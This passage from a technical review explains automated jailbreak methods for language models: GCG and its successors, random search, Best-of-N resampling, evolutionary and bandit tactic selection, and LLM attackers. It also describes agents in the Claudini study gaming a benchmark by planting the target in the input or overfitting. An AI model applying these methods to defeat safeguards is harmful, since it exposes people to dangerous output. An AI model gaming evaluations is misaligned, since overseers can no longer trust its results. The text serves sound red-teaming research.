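Later measurements found lower success rates. Li and colleagues reran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and used a separate classifier to decide which answers were harmful. The model gave exactly the target opening for 54 of 100 requests, but only 38 percent of the attacks counted as successes. So in at least 16 cases, the answer began with an offer to help but contained nothing the classifier judged harmful. Their universal GCG suffixes succeeded 27 percent of the time, far below the 84 percent reported the year before.

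### Better losses and cheaper steps

Since 2023, researchers have changed almost every part of GCG. Li and colleagues changed how the gradient is calculated. Each layer of a language model adds a correction to a running result, which also passes straight to the next layer, and the gradient travels back along both routes. Li and colleagues found that the two contributions mostly point in opposite directions, and that the direct route better predicts what a replacement will do. Halving the contribution from the corrections raised the share of exact openings from 54 to 72 percent. A second technique raised it to 87 percent, and success by the stricter judge rose from 38 to 68 percent, with hardly any extra computing.

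GCG's loss gives every token of the target the same weight, even tokens the model is already almost certain to write. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) gives more weight to tokens with a higher loss. In the toy example from the first section, "Sure" had a probability of 0.001, "here" 0.9 and "is" 0.8, which makes their losses 6.91, 0.11 and 0.22. At the simplest setting of the paper's formula, "Sure" would get 99.8 percent of the weight, so the search would focus on that word rather than on those likely to follow anyway. The paper also adds a penalty for the word "I", because nearly every refusal contains it.

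In Wang and Qi's tests on Llama-2, the new loss succeeded on 99.5 percent of requests and took 41 steps on average, while GCG succeeded on 66 percent and took 534 steps. They summarise the reduction in steps as 80 percent, but in their results it ranges from 53 percent on Mistral to 92 percent on Llama-2. They also changed how they wrote the target, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

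The tokens with the most weight were mainly about the format of the answer, such as "Sure" or "step", not its subject. That would explain why suffixes that Wang and Qi found with a single request often worked on other requests. Zou and colleagues had needed 25 requests to get a universal suffix.

Other papers reconsider GCG's fixed settings. Because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others, *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) lengthens the suffix or widens the search only after a failure. *Mask-GCG* (2025) instead shortens the suffix by removing tokens that contribute little. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) considers whether the adversarial tokens should go at the end of the prompt, since nothing in the algorithm requires it. The most recent variant, *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), keeps GCG's steps but replaces one long search with many short ones and continues the most promising.

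Running the model on every candidate string takes by far the most computation in the attack, according to Zou and colleagues. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes less computation, but it still runs the model on every candidate, which limits how much it can speed up the attack. Probe Sampling, which *Mask-GCG* describes, uses a small draft model to speed up work on the candidates.

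*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a more radical option, Soft-GCG, which keeps a blend of tokens at each position during the search instead of choosing a whole token. A blend might be 60 percent "red" and 40 percent "blue", and ordinary gradient steps adjust the proportions. Over time, the method pushes each blend towards a single token so that the result is text a user could type. The aim is to search faster than GCG with as little loss of performance as possible.

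The idea is older than GCG. GBDA, from 2021, used the same mathematical device for blending tokens, but it didn't produce a single exact string on either model in Zou and colleagues' tests. The work with AI agents contradicts what seemed true in 2023, that blending wouldn't work and searching over real tokens was the better approach.

### Unreliable attacks, and AI agents that improve them

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They generally recommended methods that work directly on text. To show how much computation gradient attacks need, they cited GCG, which uses 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimize a 20-token suffix. They added that gradient attacks also need a lot of tuning and that skilled people routinely do better. Their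 criticism carries some weight because Nasr and Carlini helped create GCG.

Gradient attacks can work well. Against one defence, which adds a specially optimised instruction to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for an attack that trained another language model to write the prompts. But an attacker can't count on such a result without adjusting the method to each new case.

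An AI agent can adjust a method, run it and look at the score. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents such as Claude Code and Codex improved the algorithms that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves. The agents received a library of more than 30 published attacks, their past results and a program that tested new attacks under a fixed computing budget. They wrote a new search algorithm, tested it, read the result and tried again, about a hundred times.

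The main test had nothing harmful in it. Each algorithm had to find 15 tokens that would make a small open model print 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the score depends only on how well it searches. These are the losses on new targets for one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Algorithm | Loss |
|---|---|
| Strongest published method, usual settings | 4.02 |
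| The same method after automatic tuning | 2.45 |
| Best from GPT-5.5 | 2.10 |
| Best from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| Best from Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |

The strongest published method already included Li and colleagues' correction to the gradient. Ordinary tuning software cut its loss by more than a third, which supports Nasr and colleagues' complaint that these attacks depend heavily on their settings. The best agents reduced the loss much further. Claude's winning algorithm combined a mild form of Li and colleagues' correction with a method that blends tokens and gradually forces each blend towards a single token. That method is related to the approach that failed badly in 2023.

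The agents made most of their progress by merging published methods and tuning the result. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The agents' few new ideas were mostly ways to escape local minima, such as changing some tokens at random after a search stops improving.

Some agents also found ways to cheat. The input had more room than the target needed, so GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting text. The resulting algorithm got an excellent score but was useless, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. In another run, Claude began trying random seeds and reusing its earlier suffixes, which lowered the loss on its practice example but didn't help on new ones. *Claudini* could catch this because it tested every algorithm on targets that the agents had never seen.

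The improvements carried over to other tasks. In a prompt injection test, the algorithms had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, print a single word instead of following the user's instruction. Claude's and Kimi's best algorithms, which the agents had developed on smaller, unrelated models, succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best tuned older method succeeded in 82 percent. When agents worked directly against an open safety filter from OpenAI, their best algorithm got past it on 80 percent of 40 harmful requests, compared with 48 percent for the best older method.

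These results weaken the case that gradient attacks are inherently unreliable, since much of the problem was evidently poor tuning. But the random-token tests used small models, several of them years old, and every algorithm in *Claudini* needs white-box access, so none can be run directly on most commercial chatbots.

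## How do automated attacks work without gradients?

An attacker without a model's weights can't compute a gradient, but can still send inputs, compare the results and discard the inputs that fail. Four families of attack work this way, and they differ in what they change and how much of the model's output the attacker has to see.

| Family | What it changes | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Tokens in a suffix | Probability that the reply starts with a chosen word | Token probabilities |
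| Best-of-N | Spelling and capitals, at random | Whether the reply complies | Replies only |
| Evolution and learned selection | Whole prompts, or the choice of known tactics | Probability of a chosen opening, or a judge's verdict | Token probabilities or replies |
| Language models as attackers | The wording of a prompt or conversation | A judge's rating, or the reply itself | Replies only |

The judge is usually another language model, which reads the reply and decides whether it complies with the request.

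### Random search over a suffix

GCG uses gradients to shortlist token replacements before testing them, while random search tests random replacements without a shortlist. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, add a suffix to the request and change a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. They keep the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure", then try another. If the toy model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.010 and a random change raises that to 0.012, the search keeps the change. If the next change lowers the probability to 0.008, the search discards that change.

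This requires less access than GCG but more than an ordinary user has, because the attacker must see the probability of the first token. In December 2023, OpenAI began to offer software developers the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for the same input even with its randomness settings turned off, so a change to the prompt could seem to help when it had not.

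Because the search accepts only improvements, it can get stuck in a local minimum. Changing several tokens at once helps. In the earlier toy example, no single replacement improves "red red", but replacing both words at once can reach "blue blue". A good starting point helps more. Andriushchenko and colleagues started the search on a harder request with a suffix that had worked on an easier one, a technique they call self-transfer. In the toy example, the search for a suffix that gets the model to explain pancakes would start with one that already works for toast.

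The researchers also wrapped each request in a hand-written template. It contained rules about how the reply should begin and which words to avoid, much like the prompts Wei and colleagues had tested, and the researchers had refined these rules one by one on GPT-3.5. Their reported success rate of 100 percent on many models therefore combines human and automated work. The results on 50 harmful requests make it possible to separate the two to some extent:

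| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | not reported | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B and 70B | 0% | not reported | 100% |

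On GPT-3.5, the template alone accounted for all of the attack's success. On the Llama models, the template failed by itself, and the attack worked only when the search was added. Every test used a template, so the results don't show whether the search would work without one. The GPT-4o results suggest that the choice of template can matter a great deal. The standard template failed on every request, and adding the search barely helped, but a template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72 percent of requests before any search began.

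The result was similar for R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG. The standard template, search and self-transfer together reached a success rate of only 12 percent. A different hand-written prompt, which included an example of the unwanted behaviour, reached 90 percent, and adding the search raised this to 100 percent.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also report a 100 percent success rate on Anthropic's Claude models, but they did not run a search on Claude because Anthropic did not reveal token probabilities. Some of the results came from suffixes found on GPT-4. Others, including the result for Claude 3 Opus, came from a feature that let developers write the beginning of Claude's reply, so they did not need to search for a good opening.

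### Best-of-N and the arithmetic of trying again

An attacker who sees only the model's replies can still send many versions of the same request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) shuffled letters, changed capitals at random and altered some characters, so that the toy request might become "hOw dO I mkae PanCakes?" They sent each version to the model and stopped when a judge classed a reply as harmful. This is a search only in a loose sense, because no attempt builds on the one before.

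The researchers tested the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 percent of them. The success rate rose to 41 percent with up to 100 altered versions of each request, and to 78 percent with up to 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests with up to 10,000 versions. A hundred attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9 and succeeded on half the requests. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but they counted incomplete answers as successes if they were relevant.

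These numbers are less surprising once one works out what repetition does. Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, independent of the others, then 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. With 300 attempts, it is about 95 percent.

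The formula describes a single request, but a test averages over many. If every request had been equally likely to succeed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on each attempt, a success rate of 41 percent after 100 attempts would imply a q of about 0.005, and the rate would have passed 99 percent by 1,000 attempts. The actual rate was only 78 percent after 10,000 attempts.

Unequal difficulty explains the gap. In the following example, the average chance of success on one attempt is 1 percent in both columns, but in the last column half the requests are much easier than the other half:

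| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Half at 1.99%, half at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

Attacks succeed on the easy requests early, and after that the success rate rises only as fast as they succeed on the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues found that largely the same requests were hard for most of the models they tested.

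They fitted a power law to their measured curves, −log(success rate) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve −log(success rate), however many attempts the attacker had already made. They used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate on text after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

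Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how requests that each follow the fast formula can produce such a slow curve when averaged. They confirmed in the Best-of-N data that individual requests followed the formula, then proved that the average settles into a power law only if enough requests have a q close to zero. More precisely, the density of requests near zero has to be proportional to q^(b−1), so a smaller b means more very hard requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. Every request eventually worked on it, so no very hard requests slowed the average, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

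*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the very hardest requests are rarer than a power law needs, so b grows slowly with the number of attempts. A fixed power law would therefore underestimate attack success at large N. Hughes and colleagues had noticed a slight curve of this kind for GPT-4o, and their forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli's fits to 100 variants per request also predicted results at 10,000, but the main data included 300 replies to each variant, so forecasting this way still takes many queries. Most of the experiments also added noise to the embeddings of small open models instead of misspelling text.

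Best-of-N's success depends on randomness in both the altered request and the model, which normally picks each token by chance. Across 500 attempts, altered text succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeating the plain request, depending on the model. Best-of-N still worked when the model's randomness was minimized, although its success rate on Gemini Pro fell by 27.7 percentage points. The jailbreaks it finds are not very dependable. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, the prompts worked 46 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15 percent on Gemini Pro.

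Repeated sampling takes far fewer attempts when the prompt is better. Hughes and colleagues put a long series of examples of compliance before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples alone succeeded 6.3 percent of the time. Combining them with Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach a 74 percent success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

In *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a larger effect. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B behind SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess each request before answering it. Random misspellings got past SAGE on only 3 of 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each. Disguising a request as code to complete worked on 4.7 percent of single attempts, but sending each disguised request 100 times worked at least once for 67 percent of the requests.

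The attack's text never changed, so the attack did not improve between the first attempt and the hundredth. The SAGE defense has the model judge the request and answer it in the same reply, so each new attempt also gave the safety check another chance to fail. In a later run with SAGE, turning off the model's randomness cut the number of requests on which the attack succeeded from 59 to 16. Without SAGE, the same change cut it only from 96 to 83.

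The disguise mattered too, since only 7 percent of requests got past SAGE when sent undisguised, also 100 times each. The requests again varied widely in difficulty. If every attempt had had a 4.7 percent chance of success, about 99 percent of requests would have succeeded at least once. On two other models, the rate rose from 1.8 to 22 percent and from 0.2 to 15 percent.

The 67 percent also includes some fairly harmless answers. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with practically useful details, the figure for Llama fell to 24 percent.

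### Evolving prompts and choosing tactics

Unlike Best-of-N, an evolutionary search, or genetic algorithm, builds on earlier attempts. It keeps a population of prompts, combines parts of the best ones and makes small changes to the combined prompts. The best-known example is AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), named after the hand-written DAN prompts.

AutoDAN starts with a hand-written jailbreak and has a language model reword it in many ways. AutoDAN then scores every version with GCG's loss, which requires token probabilities but no gradients. The best prompts pass unchanged to the next round. The algorithm then picks parents from the rest, favoring prompts with better scores, and swaps sentences between them. Finally, a language model rewords some of the offspring.

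With the toy model, one parent prompt might be "You are a chef in a play. The audience is hungry." and another "This is a cookery exam. Clear answers get more marks." Swapping their second sentences gives "You are a chef in a play. Clear answers get more marks." If this prompt makes the model more likely to start explaining pancakes, it will probably become a parent too.

A simple version of AutoDAN that swapped whole sentences got stuck, so Liu and colleagues added a search over words. Each word gets the average score of the prompts that contain it, and words with high scores replace near-synonyms elsewhere. With this change, the loss kept falling. The search starts with prose and mostly rearranges or rewords it, so it tends to end with prose too. This was deliberate, because a simple filter for improbable text can catch GCG's unreadable suffixes.

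Not every evolutionary attack produces sentences. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) evolves suffixes by cutting two strings at a random point, swapping their ends and then replacing a token at random. Other recent attacks use feedback to guide the changes. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) adjusts how often it makes random changes based on whether the search is progressing, since too few leave it stuck and too many destroy what already works. In *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026), a language model creates, rewrites and combines the prompts, and receives feedback on earlier ones to help it identify which parts were useful.

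An attacker can also learn which existing tactics to use, without changing the tactics themselves. A system called WildTeaming instead chooses tactics at random. It draws on 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet, picks a request and some tactics, and asks a language model to write a prompt that uses them. One request and two tactics can be combined in more than 8 trillion ways, and WildTeaming doesn't use its successes to decide which combinations to try next.

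*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random choice with a bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may pay better or worse.

In each round, the program draws 500 random combinations. A very small neural network, with about 2,200 adjustable numbers in its simplest form, estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a score for each combination from its range of plausible values and picks the combination with the highest score, so it sometimes chooses an uncertain option over one with a better average. An attacker model writes the prompt, the target replies, a judge decides whether the attack worked,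 and the network updates its estimates. The network receives numerical summaries of what the texts mean, so a success with one pirate story also raises its estimates for other pirate stories. The program removes successful combinations from later rounds so that it can't repeat them.

Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on each of three open models, with a cautious setting that explored widely and an aggressive one that favoured what had worked:

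| Target | Random combination | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The gain is large, but the bandit algorithm chose the requests as well as the tactics, so some of the improvement may come from picking requests the model was more likely to answer rather than from better tactics.

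A test on HarmBench avoids this problem because it fixes the requests. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the system eventually found a jailbreak for nearly every request on both models tested. However, it had already trained for 10,000 rounds, which took 70 to 120 hours of computing on graphics processors, and it had 150 attempts at each request. By the formula for repeated attempts, even a 3 percent chance per attempt would give a 99 percent success rate over 150 attempts on equally hard requests. The figures for competing methods came from earlier publications, and nobody had tested the system on closed commercial models.

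Most of the tactics that succeeded against Llama-3-70B were forms of fiction, role-play, disguise and false claims of legitimacy. People had already invented all of these, and the bandit algorithm learned when to use them.

### Language models as attackers

A language model can also write the whole attack. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores the result. The attacker then uses this feedback to revise the prompt. This resembles what a person does by hand, and it needs access only to the target's replies. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) refines PAIR by following several lines of revision at once and dropping the less promising ones.

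Hughes and colleagues built a version of PAIR that looks for a universal opening passage instead of rewriting one request. GPT-4o wrote a passage, tried it on four requests at once and revised it up to 30 times, stopping early if it worked on all four. For text inputs, this produced useful passages for some models but failed on Claude.

The best kind of attack depends strongly on the target model. In HarmBench results quoted by Andriushchenko and colleagues, GCG succeeded 30 percent of the time on Llama-2-13B, compared with 15 percent for PAIR and 14 percent for TAP. On R2D2, which had been trained to resist GCG, GCG succeeded only 6 percent of the time, but PAIR reached 48 percent and TAP 61 percent. R2D2's training against strings of odd tokens evidently gave it much less protection against the ordinary sentences that PAIR and TAP generate.

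PAIR's attacker learns only from the attempts still in its context. *ForgeDAN* (2025) describes AutoDAN-Turbo, which keeps strategies from earlier sessions and recombines them. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights. The attacker writes many prompts and receives a reward when the target complies, which trains it to write more prompts like the successful ones.

*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes "investigator agents" trained in this way. The agents found strategies that people can understand, such as repetition or putting a summary before the request. According to the survey, even agents with about a billion weights could jailbreak much larger models.

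In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply, to attack nine other models. In each conversation, the attacker received one of 70 harmful goals and had ten turns to get the target to help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where a 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

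The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14 percent "across all model combinations". This is the percentage of goals, not conversations, that succeeded. Of the 70 goals, 68 received the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, and a goal counted as a success even if it failed in the other 35.

The results for individual targets are more informative, although they too count a goal as soon as any of the four attackers succeeds:

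| Target | Goals with at least one top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

DeepSeek-V3 accounts for most of the headline figure, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer for only two goals. The attackers varied as much as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90 percent of the goals against at least one target, compared with 12.86 percent for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's.

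Counting individual replies gives a much lower number again. Even for cybercrime, the category with the most successes, only 7.89 percent of replies received the top score. This figure understates the danger, because many replies come from the harmless early part of a conversation and an attacker needs only one useful reply.

Hagendorff and colleagues showed that the conversations made a difference. When they put the same requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant model, DeepSeek-V3, received the top score on only 4.28 percent of them. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of the goals, and only four of 900 replies received the top score. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential, but results from one weaker attacker are weak evidence for that, and Qwen3 235B's poor results show that a reasoning model can fail at the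 task too.

All of these attacks used ordinary language rather than strings of random tokens. The attackers flattered the target or built rapport in about 85 percent of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69 percent and posed hypothetical situations in 66 percent. Most of these methods came from the researchers' instructions, which suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to handle refusals. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't seem able to do it.

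## Why do repeated runs produce many different attacks?

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10^90 forms. If only one in 10^60 of them made a model comply with a given request, there would still be 10^30 working suffixes. That rate is only an illustration, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and for some requests there may be no working suffix at all. But it shows how there can be a huge number of working suffixes even though random guessing would almost certainly never find one. A search guided by a score can find one, and a second search may well find a different one.

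The number of attack strings matters to a defender, but so does the number of different weaknesses they exploit. Each weakness might need its own fix, so a million strings that all exploit the same one might need only a single fix.

### What makes two runs diverge

Two runs of the same algorithm can differ in the starting string, the random choice of candidates, the requests they train on and the source models. The source models are the open models whose loss the search lowers.

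The original GCG runs began from a string that Zou and colleagues call arbitrary, and Kolter explained that the suffix tokens "all started off as exclamation points". The variety in their transfer tests came from running the search twice on the Vicuna models with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and a third time with two Guanaco models added. For two older methods, PEZ and GBDA, they started from 16 random sequences for each target and kept the best result. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes GCG's first suffix as random, as writers often do, but that description fits PEZ and GBDA better than the original GCG runs.

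A different seed is enough to separate two runs almost immediately. At each step, GCG draws 512 candidates from a shortlist of 5,120 replacements, so any particular replacement has a probability p of about 0.095 of turning up. Both runs keep the best replacement they happen to draw. They make the same choice if both draw the best one on the shortlist, or if both miss it and draw the second best, and so on:

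p² + p²(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)⁴ + … = p / (2 − p) ≈ 0.05

Two runs from the same string therefore have about a 5 percent chance of making the same first change. Once the suffixes differ, their gradients and shortlists differ too. In the earlier worked example, GCG kept "Tuesday", but with another seed it might never have drawn that word and would then have continued from "kettle".

Changing the requests or the source models has a more basic effect because it changes the loss function. A suffix with a low total loss on requests about pancakes and waffles may have a high total loss on requests about pancakes and toast.

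*Breadth Beats Depth* uses the variation between random seeds to find a stronger attack. The method starts ten runs from the same suffix with different seeds, stops each after 30 steps, and continues the four most promising for 50 more steps each, for a total of 500 steps. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting suffix worked on 78.7 percent of 200 requests, compared with 43.7 percent for a single run of 500 steps.

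Variety explains only part of that gain. The method also chooses among suffixes by a new rule, which gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. When the researchers kept the short runs but chose the final suffix by average loss, as GCG does, the success rate was 55 percent. The short runs had evidently produced some much better suffixes that selection by average loss missed.

These results call for some caution. The new method took 195 minutes and the single long run took 471, which is too large a difference if both ran the same number of steps. According to a note under another table, the standard deviations there are placeholders still to be filled in.

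### How much the starting suffix matters

A better starting suffix can make a search much shorter. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) compared several starting suffixes on one harmful request and found that the loss fell faster when the search began with a suffix developed for another request than when it began with random tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues' self-transfer relies on the same effect.

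Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tested this more widely. Their method, DeGCG, first looks for a suffix that makes the model begin with a word such as "Sure", whatever the request. It then uses that suffix as the start of an ordinary search for the full target. The two stages together take 500 steps, the same as the GCG runs they compared it with. The first stage can also use a different model from the second, so the researchers could try four starts on each target model. These are the results on Llama-2:

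| Where the starting suffix came from | Success on test requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG, no first stage | 19.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 25.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 28.9% |
| Starling-LM | 29.6% |
| Llama-2 itself | 39.0% |

All four starting points helped on Llama-2, which was hard to attack. On Mistral, ordinary GCG already succeeded 84.4 percent of the time, and the four starting points had success rates between 78.6 and 86.8 percent, so two or three of them were no better than ordinary GCG. Each starting point has only one success rate per model, so normal variation between seeds could account for some of the differences.

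The starting string also seems to matter more after developers have hardened a model. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), the forbidden output is the word "purple". Against models trained further to avoid it, GCG needed longer suffixes and more steps, and sometimes a starting string that the researchers had written by hand. A search could still succeed without these changes, but it was less likely to. Finding one suffix took an average of 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

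A search that begins near a working suffix can succeed without moving far from it, so an attacker who starts many runs from the same good suffix may collect similar strings rather than varied ones.

### Do different suffixes work on different requests?

As the first section explained, Zou and colleagues succeeded on many more requests when they tried four suffixes on each. The four were the suffixes from their three runs and a longer one made by joining those three together. The results for each are more informative than the total:

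| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| From Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% |
| At least one of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% |

Repeated attempts can raise the success rate by luck alone. But Zou and colleagues set the randomness of both models to zero, so sending the same suffix again should have produced much the same answer. Nearly all of the gain after four attempts must therefore have come from differences between the suffixes.

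On GPT-3.5, the joined suffix accounts for most of that gain. A shorter suffix worked where the joined one failed on about 27 of the 388 requests, which added 7 percentage points. On GPT-4, the joined suffix did worse than its parts, apparently because it was too long for the model to interpret reliably. GPT-4 often responded with a request for clarification. Trying all four suffixes still added 12.4 percentage points to the result of the best single suffix, so they don't all succeed on the same requests.

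The suffixes' successes overlap a lot, however. If the suffixes had succeeded independently of one another, at least one of the four would have worked on up to 95 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 and 77 percent with GPT-4. If the weaker suffixes had worked only where the strongest one did, the rates would have been 79.6 and 34.5 percent. The actual rates for both models are closer to these lower figures. As with Best-of-N, some requests seem to be hard whatever text the attacker adds.

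This still doesn't show that an attacker needs separate runs. A fair test would also try four slightly altered copies of the best suffix, because Hughes and colleagues found that even random misspellings can turn a refusal into an answer.

Liao and Sun ran a single search for a universal suffix on Llama-2 and saved the best string found so far at each step, which gave them 257 strings. Neighbouring strings in such a series differ very little. The string with the lowest loss worked on 39 percent of 100 new requests, while at least one of the 257 worked on 94 percent. Llama-2 always chose its most likely next token in this test, so random sampling does not explain the difference. An attacker can evidently get much of the benefit of variety by trying the intermediate strings from one search.

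### How many working suffixes have researchers found?

GCG normally keeps one string from each run and discards the rest. Liao and Sun kept every candidate that GCG had tested and tried them all on the model, using 30 requests and a separate search for each:

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per request (steps × 256) | 256,000 | 128,000 |
| Requests on which the lowest-loss suffix worked | 20% | 93% |
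| Requests on which any candidate worked | 77% | 100% |
| Different working suffixes per successful request | 12,321 | 46,205 |

For requests where at least one candidate worked, roughly 5 percent of the candidates worked on Llama-2 and 36 percent on Vicuna. These percentages can't replace the made-up figure of one in 10^60 at the start of this section, because they come from strings near the path of a successful search, where working suffixes should be far more common than elsewhere.

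Many of the strings in these counts are also nearly identical. Each candidate differs from the current suffix in one token, so two candidates from the same step differ in at most two tokens. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that suffixes from different steps can differ much more. The 12,321 strings are therefore better understood as a long series of variations than as separate discoveries. A filter that blocks exact strings, though, would have to list each variation separately.

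The experiment also explains why GCG's usual choice so often failed. On Llama-2, some suffixes had a low total loss on the target but a high loss on its first word. The model then began with a word such as "Sorry" and continued with a refusal, so its high probability of writing the rest of the target once past the first word made no difference. Other suffixes worked despite having a higher total loss.

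Liao and Sun then used the successful strings to train a language model, AmpleGCG, that writes suffixes directly. They trained it on 318 requests, each paired with suffixes that had worked on it. AmpleGCG could produce 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. For 99 of 100 test requests, at least one of the 200 suffixes worked on Llama-2. On average, 11 different suffixes worked per request, and this rose to 38 when AmpleGCG wrote 1,000.

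None of AmpleGCG's suffixes matched any of the 192,000 that GCG had produced for the test requests. They also differed more from one another. Turning one of the 200 into another took an average of 70 edits, compared with 28 for GCG's strings. Liao and Sun take this as a sign that the model found new vulnerabilities, but the evidence is fairly weak. With 10^90 possible strings, two very similar methods could easily produce no exact matches. Liao and Sun had also set AmpleGCG to avoid repeating itself, and the edit count includes the suffixes that failed.

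A later test by Kumar and colleagues used a second, stricter judge and got lower numbers for the same model. With 200 attempts, AmpleGCG succeeded on 90 percent of requests and found about seven working suffixes for each. Their improved version, AmpleGCG-Plus, reached 95 percent and about ten. It was trained on about 100 times as many examples, and in one test it had copied 22 of its 65 successful suffixes from the training data.

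A model can learn to write these strings, which suggests that they have something in common. Kumar and colleagues found that a generator worked better if it began as a model already trained on ordinary language, even though the strings look like gibberish. With 100 attempts per request, such generators succeeded on 93 to 96 percent of requests, while generators trained from scratch on suffixes alone succeeded on 74 to 78 percent.

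AmpleGCG also shows that a search can fail even when a working suffix exists. For 56 requests in the test set, GCG had run a separate search for each request, and none of its candidates had worked on Llama-2. For 80 percent of these requests, at least one of the 257 universal strings worked, and AmpleGCG succeeded on all 56 with 1,000 attempts per request.

### Do different suffixes work in the same way?

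Two suffixes can share no tokens and still have the same effect inside the model. Researchers check for this by looking at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

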